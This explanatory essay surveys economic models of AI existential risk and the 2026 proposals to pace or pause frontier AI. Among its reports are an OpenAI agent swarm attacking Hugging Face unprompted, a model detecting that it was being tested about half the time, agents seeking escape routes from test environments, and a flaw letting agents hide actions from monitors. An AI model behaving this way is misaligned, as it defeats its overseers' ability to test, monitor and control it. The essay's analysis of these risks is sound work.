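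Caring more about the distant future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not affect the death rate, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. The last figure is so high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

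Under this reasoning, a 10 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, which would make them more cautious.

Jones's calculations compare using AI with not using it, so they do not show whether it would be better to wait. He notes that it may be best to wait until people cannot reduce the risk any further, and only then decide whether the gamble is worthwhile. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

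### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much the public should pay to make it safer. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual income per person of about $85,000.

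To turn this into a budget, Jones has to estimate how much safety the money would buy. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, with a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly 2 percent of its income on AI safety.

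In his fuller model, society should spend much more. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Society should then spend 15.8 percent of its income each year. When he varies the assumptions, the average is above 8 percent, and in most cases the figure is at least 1 percent. These results give no weight to future generations.

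The recommended spending depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the risk is 0.5 percent and spending a year's income would remove half of the avoidable risk, the best share of income to spend is 8.3 percent. If it would remove only a quarter, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. Jones's argument that Covid justifies large spending is therefore incomplete without evidence that AI safety research reduces the risk.

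The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares human welfare in scenarios ranging from abundance to extinction. They find that an ideal planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of a hostile AI takeover, even if that risk were low. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, it might prefer not to develop such AI at all. As in Jones's work, the exception is when welfare rises with wealth without limit, so that enough wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction.

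### Can people learn about harms without using AI?

Waiting is more attractive if people learn something in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a society that gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, even if few people use it. In their model, some industries may be unable to give up the technology once they depend on it. They conclude that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If a more productive technology can also do more damage, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

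Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover the harms only by using the technology. He argues that faster adoption often helps in that case, because people find problems and respond to them sooner. The argument is stronger if they can stop using the technology when something goes wrong.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system has a hidden flaw, and researchers would have a 30 percent chance of finding it each year without anyone using the system. If they find nothing after five years, the chance of a flaw is only 4 percent, so waiting has been useful. Now suppose researchers learn only from use, and one company in ten uses the system. Their chance of finding the flaw falls to 3 percent a year, and if they find nothing after five years, the chance of a flaw is still about 18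 percent.

Slower adoption also does not reduce the harm in this second case. People would take an average of 3.3 years to find the flaw at full use and 33 years at a tenth of that use, so the total use before discovery would be the same. A slow start helps only if the damage grows faster than use, for example because companies become dependent on the system.

Which account is more realistic depends on the harm. Before releasing a model, engineers can test whether it can design a virus, but they may not discover that it treats some loan applicants unfairly until banks have used it on real customers. A country can also learn from a technology's use elsewhere. The United States learned of thalidomide's dangers from countries where patients were already taking it. This would not help with an AI system that could cause a worldwide catastrophe from a single country.

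In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that regulators can choose without knowing how people will learn. They judge each policy by its result under the least favourable way of learning, and show that an adaptive speed limit, which regulators change as they learn, does best by this measure. This result is useful to a regulator who does not know whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are right, though other policies may do better in more likely cases.

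### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive now will die unless medicine improves enormously. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 400, then on expected years of life alone, they should accept up to a 90 percent chance of immediate death rather than give up superintelligence forever.

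Patients might do better still by waiting for the surgeons to improve, but some would die in the meantime. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, delaying superintelligence by a year must lower that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points (0.75 percent of the 80 percent chance of success) to improve the chance that a person alive today lives to benefit from it.

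Someone who also cares about future generations should usually be willing to wait longer. Deaths during the delay matter less if new people replace those who die, whereas extinction would prevent all later lives. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom's paper and the literature on existential risk is therefore about whose interests count.

Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best plan is to advance quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers might learn more from a pause at that point because they could study the dangerous system, or one close to it, with help from capable AI. But he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example if unused computer chips accumulated and allowed a sudden leap in AI capabilities afterwards.

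### A ceiling and a deadline

Bostrom's advice is useful only if somebody is able to pause, and a government may fear that pausing would let a rival country overtake it. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can limit both the danger and the delay.

One model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In the model, companies start by using half of their computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months, and better AI also speeds up the research. Half of the gain in capability therefore comes in the last three months.

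The monthly hazard rate is:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Gan measures state risk as state hazard and transition risk as step hazard. He assumes that a given step is equally dangerous at any speed, as in the Russian roulette model. Each increase of about 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

The regulator promises to keep the combined monthly hazard at or below 4.92 percent, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan does not model the rival's choices, so the 12-month deadline stands for the time the rival would need to catch up.

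Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, which would leave only a 6 percent chance of surviving one month. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05. If companies used all their computing power for safety, S would grow by about 0.236 a month. Using 20 times the usual share makes research only 2.74 times as fast, because each extra unit of computing power adds less. The minimum time is:

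4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can satisfy both promises. In practice, the threshold would be somewhat higher, because the companies also have to develop the AI.

### Learning first

Gan finds a rule that comes fairly close to this limit. Companies use all their computing power for safety research for the first year, then follow the original development schedule a year late. Because their computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and they use the rest for safety. Companies that follow this rule can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes.

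At that lower productivity, the total chance of catastrophe under the rule is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the rule's benefit, because the 75 percent assumes the higher productivity, at which the rule would leave a risk of 2 percent.

Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, even though they would receive no services for the first 30 months. The loss is this small only because Gan expects services to become so valuable later that, even at full speed, the first two years provide just 7 percent of the five-year total. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

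Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from the promises. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, companies could spend 7.5 months learning instead of a year and continue to serve some customers afterwards. The five-year loss would be 4.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard still allows a high total risk. Thirty months at 4.92 percent would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The total risk under Gan's rule is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

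A ceiling can increase the risk if safety research is weak. Gan simulates companies that slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling. When safety research is a quarter as productive, they finish 52 months behind schedule. He adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, and finds that the slower path raises it to 95 percent because people are exposed to dangerous models for many more months.

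### When to pause

Gan's model can also test Bostrom's advice to pause late. A month's pause reduces total risk if:

m × A > w

Here m is the fraction by which a month of research lowers later hazards, A is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. At first A is large and w is small, but later A is smaller because much of the danger has passed, and w is larger because the current model is itself dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a pause that moves computing power from capability to safety research stops being worthwhile after about 16.7 months.

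A year-long pause of this kind at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive with more capable models, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but this still leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately. Even if Bostrom is right that researchers learn more later, Gan's figures give little reason to delay a pause for that alone. The case for waiting would be stronger if early safety research taught people almost nothing about later systems.

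It also matters whether companies pause or just slow down. In one of Gan's examples, where safety research achieves nothing, permanently using a smaller share of computing power for capability research raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, because companies spend longer at every dangerous level. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost as much, because the early models are fairly safe and companies accumulate computing power that they then use to pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. But this benefit depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

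### One group's judgments

Gan's main inputs are judgments rather than measurements. They come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It supplied the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 18 months of development and the one year a rival would need to catch up.

Gan estimated how productive safety research is from another of its judgments, that strict safety rules would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, and he treated those rules as a 12-month pause. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 40 percent risk to 0.51. For the hazard to fall that much in a year, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This rate is inferred from the judgment rather than observed in actual research.

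The conclusions are sensitive to this judgment. If the group had thought that the same pause would reduce the risk only to 60 percent, Gan's method would give 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3, and no rule could meet both the same ceiling and the same deadline.

The estimate of 75 percent is also much higher than most others. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. He shows that a lower estimate would not change the minimum productivity of safety research if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. But it would make a 30-month loss of services harder to justify.

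### How much safety a month of delay buys

The simple test for people alive today shows how much depends on the productivity of safety research. Let r be the fraction of the remaining risk that a month's delay removes, and let d be the fraction of people who die each month, about 0.06 percent. Waiting improves a person's chance of living to benefit from superintelligence as long as the risk of catastrophe is above:

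d / (d + r)

| Share of remaining risk removed each month | Risk at which people should stop waiting |
|---|---|
| 8.3% (Gan's scenario) | 0.75% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 38% |

In Gan's scenario, almost anyone who takes the danger seriously should want to wait. If a month's delay removes only 1 percent of the risk, the threshold above which someone should want to wait falls between 5 and 10 percent, the range of surveyed AI researchers' median estimates. If the delay removes only 0.1 percent of the risk, even someone who puts the risk at one in three should want to go ahead. Concern for future generations would lower these thresholds, and other dangers during the wait would raise them.

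There is some evidence that safety research is becoming more productive. Chen and colleagues, for example, used AI agents to correct faults in small models. But they measured behaviour on benchmarks, and nobody knows how to estimate how much a better score reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers could at least test how much of what they learn from one generation of models applies to the next. If most of it does, an early pause is worth much more than if they have to start again each time.

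## The proposals to slow frontier AI and the objections

In 2026 many of the people building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, asked for ways to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

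The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI becomes more capable. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

### What Amodei proposes

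In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. First, AI had improved much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

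He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. Bostrom argues for pausing late on similar grounds.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and those countries' governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to NDTV Profit, he considers agreements on dangerous uses and safety testing more achievable than a global slowdown.

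In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block training, internal use or release.
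3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of ability without meeting the safety standards for that level.

The fourth principle is the speed limit. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

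### Pacing, pausing and banning

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that supporters of pacing do not agree on what it means in practice. He distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops all progress for a time. Pacing lets progress continue at a speed that depends on how well society can cope.

All these proposals concern the development of more powerful systems. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do today, and businesses and scientists could keep finding new uses for it.

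| Proposal | What it limits | How long the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer if an agency decides |
| Older-AI rule | Using recently trained AI for AI research | Nine months for each model |
| Checkpoint | Going beyond a set level of ability | Until the company shows that its safeguards are good enough |
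| Computing limit | The computing power for training one model | Indefinitely, but the limit slowly rises |
| Ban | Building AI too powerful for people to control | Permanently |

The older-AI rule comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Li Gan used in his model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) quotes it as one of the group's options for pacing American companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed the ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects both a ban and a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

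OpenAI favours checkpoints, and its *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It would base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text developers choose, and a small improvement in prediction might bring a large increase in dangerous skills.

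A checkpoint is attractive because it delays a safe model very little, but its value depends on how good the safety tests are. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. A limit on computing power does not depend on such tests, but engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

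### How much time a waiting period would buy

The speed limit would probably gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

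The difference is slight, judging roughly by the British estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a new model can complete tasks about 7 percent longer than a model two weeks older can, and about a third longer than one 60 days older. It can complete tasks almost four times as long as a model nine months older can, so the older-AI rule would slow research much more.

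Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if each one stopped all progress. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when he should stop.

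A delay of 126 days could still be useful. If each month of safety research removed 8.3 percent of the later hazard, as in Gan's scenario, the delay would remove about 30 percent of it. If each month removed only 1 percent, the delay would remove about 4 percent.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried slowing down on their own.

| Company | What it paused | Reason | Length |
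|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its largest training run | Its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks |
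| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | To get better at spotting misuse | Still in force on 30 November |

OpenAI used the August pause to tighten its security and run more safety tests. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The September pause also ended when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company restricted internet access and had teams of agents look for ways out of their closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet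 that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

Outside evaluators have not confirmed all the repairs. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but in October the two groups said they had not verified this.

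Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also began reviewing its training data and requiring more secure computers for its most sensitive models, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

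These cases show that a company can stop for a few weeks and do useful work in that time. But most of the reported results concern security, where engineers can find a specific flaw and repair it. It is harder to know whether six weeks have made a model's aims more trustworthy. The companies also decided for themselves when they had done enough.

### Rivals

President Trump's main objection is that slowing down would let China catch up. In September he said that the United States was ahead in AI and that "I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI. But his administration accepts some safety measures. Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

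Chinese officials and scientists have their own objections. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In December, Free Press Journal reported remarks by two senior figures at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry that keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

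Their positions are closer to Amodei's than this suggests. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants companies to report incidents, which is also part of Amodei's first principle. But the aviation industry could recover from its crashes and learn from them, which may not be possible after an AI failure. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan, warned that AI companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it.

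A longer slowdown would help rivals more. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay would fit within that lead, but an extra year or two would not if China continued at full speed. Amodei therefore also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, slowing American development would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the full delay.

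A company that pauses alone could fall further behind its rivals as AI takes over research. Rodriguez imagines OpenAI stopping for a month while a rival's AI does several months of work. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, and she concludes that someone should impose the same rules on every company.

### A model of the race

The race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues helps explain why companies that fear a catastrophe might still hurry. In the model, companies compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the mental work people do. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, so improving its chance of being first leaves less for making AGI safe. If more companies share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of those resources to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

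A much simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n equal companies and each puts a share x of its resources into speed. A company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins is 1 − x. If each wants only to win safely, they all choose:

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Two companies would each put a third of their resources into speed, so the chance of disaster would be 33 percent. With five companies, both figures would rise to 44 percent because each company would have more rivals to beat, even though none would be more reckless.

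Once the market is large enough, companies in the model race for a prize with a negative expected value. This can make sense if a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever causes it. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, but a company that lets its rival win can expect −15. Each therefore races, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

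In such a case, a binding agreement would leave both companies better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, limits on resources, mergers and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on market size. A policy that cuts every company's budget could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier.

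An agreement also has to let each side check on the other. Embedded evaluators could do this for companies, but governments are much less likely to admit foreign inspectors to their most secret projects. After their September summit, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents, but Free Press Journal describes the status of both as unclear.

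### Built-up chips and ideas

If companies stop training new models but keep buying chips and inventing better methods, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when training resumes. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a company would have four times as much computing power after a year's pause, and its next model might be much more capable than anything people had learned to control. Society would then have less time to adjust to each new ability, even though the first one arrived later.

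annawang gives this as a reason to delay the use of new models within a company but not the training of their successors. Companies would still move forward in small steps, and evaluators could examine each one. The disadvantage is that the dangerous model already exists during the wait, so someone could steal it or it might try to escape.

Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining could cause only a small build-up. At the same rate of growth, the company would have about 17 percent more computing power when it started pretraining. A longer delay would need a limit on how quickly companies could use what they had accumulated. A slowly rising ceiling on computing power could limit the use of chips, but not of ideas, which are difficult to measure or ration.

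This objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that ends all at once. A pause may still be no worse than no pause, because researchers may learn enough during it to manage a larger step.

### Power over the limits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei wants to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let today's leading AI companies keep newcomers out.

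Parts of Amodei's plan reduce this danger. The authorities would have to follow clear procedures before blocking a model, and individual states could pass stricter laws. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the regulations. The rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This would exempt small firms, but only until they became serious competitors, when the leaders would have most reason to want the rules enforced.

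The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has nearly the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak. He thinks a company could file the required risk reports without being honest about the risks, and says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised. Both criticisms may be right, since a large company could mislead a regulator that could still shut down a small one.

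Reducing the number of companies could make the race less dangerous but also give the remaining companies more power. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who supports common standards and independent auditors, also warned against concentrating control over AI in a few hands. Common limits on several companies would partly avoid this tradeoff.

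Leaving development unlimited could also concentrate power, if one company's self-improving AI pulled far ahead. As long as frontier training takes huge data centres, pacing would not need anything like Bostrom's universal surveillance, because inspectors could watch just a few companies. Pacing would become more intrusive if better methods let small groups train equally dangerous models.

### The cost of later cures and defences

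Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Existing models can still help researchers during a slowdown, but they may not do everything that later ones could.

We can estimate how much a 126-day delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to be justified. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million yearly deaths as soon as it arrived. The delay would then lead to about 2 million more deaths, so it would have to lower the chance that all 8 billion people die by at least 0.026 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to lower that chance by 0.26 points. Removing 4 percent of a 5 percent extinction risk would lower it by 0.2 points, which is more than enough in the first case but not quite enough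 in the second. This estimate counts only people alive today.

Slower progress could also delay defences. Amodei thinks well-made AI will be among the best tools for stopping AI that someone has built carelessly or uses maliciously. Anthropic therefore exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait if it has found the model safe to use internally. This is differential technology development within a single company. But a company could exploit such an exemption by describing much of its ordinary research as safety work, a form of safetywashing.

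The exemption does not help people outside the company. While Anthropic holds back a new model, hospitals and water companies cannot use it to find flaws in their own systems, and criminals can keep using existing open models. Giving trusted defenders early access would help, but each additional user would make theft or misuse more likely.

### What researchers and the public want

AI researchers were divided about the speed of progress in the last large survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of rivals should not have influenced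 their answers. But the researchers answered before AI agents were doing much AI research or had carried out cyberattacks.

The more recent July letter shows that many people inside the companies want the ability to slow down, but because it is not a survey, it doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

The American public seems more cautious than the researchers were. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Rodriguez says two-thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast. People who think this can still oppose a particular law, especially if they expect China to ignore it.

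Public opinion may soon have more effect on policy. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want a law on AI. Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.
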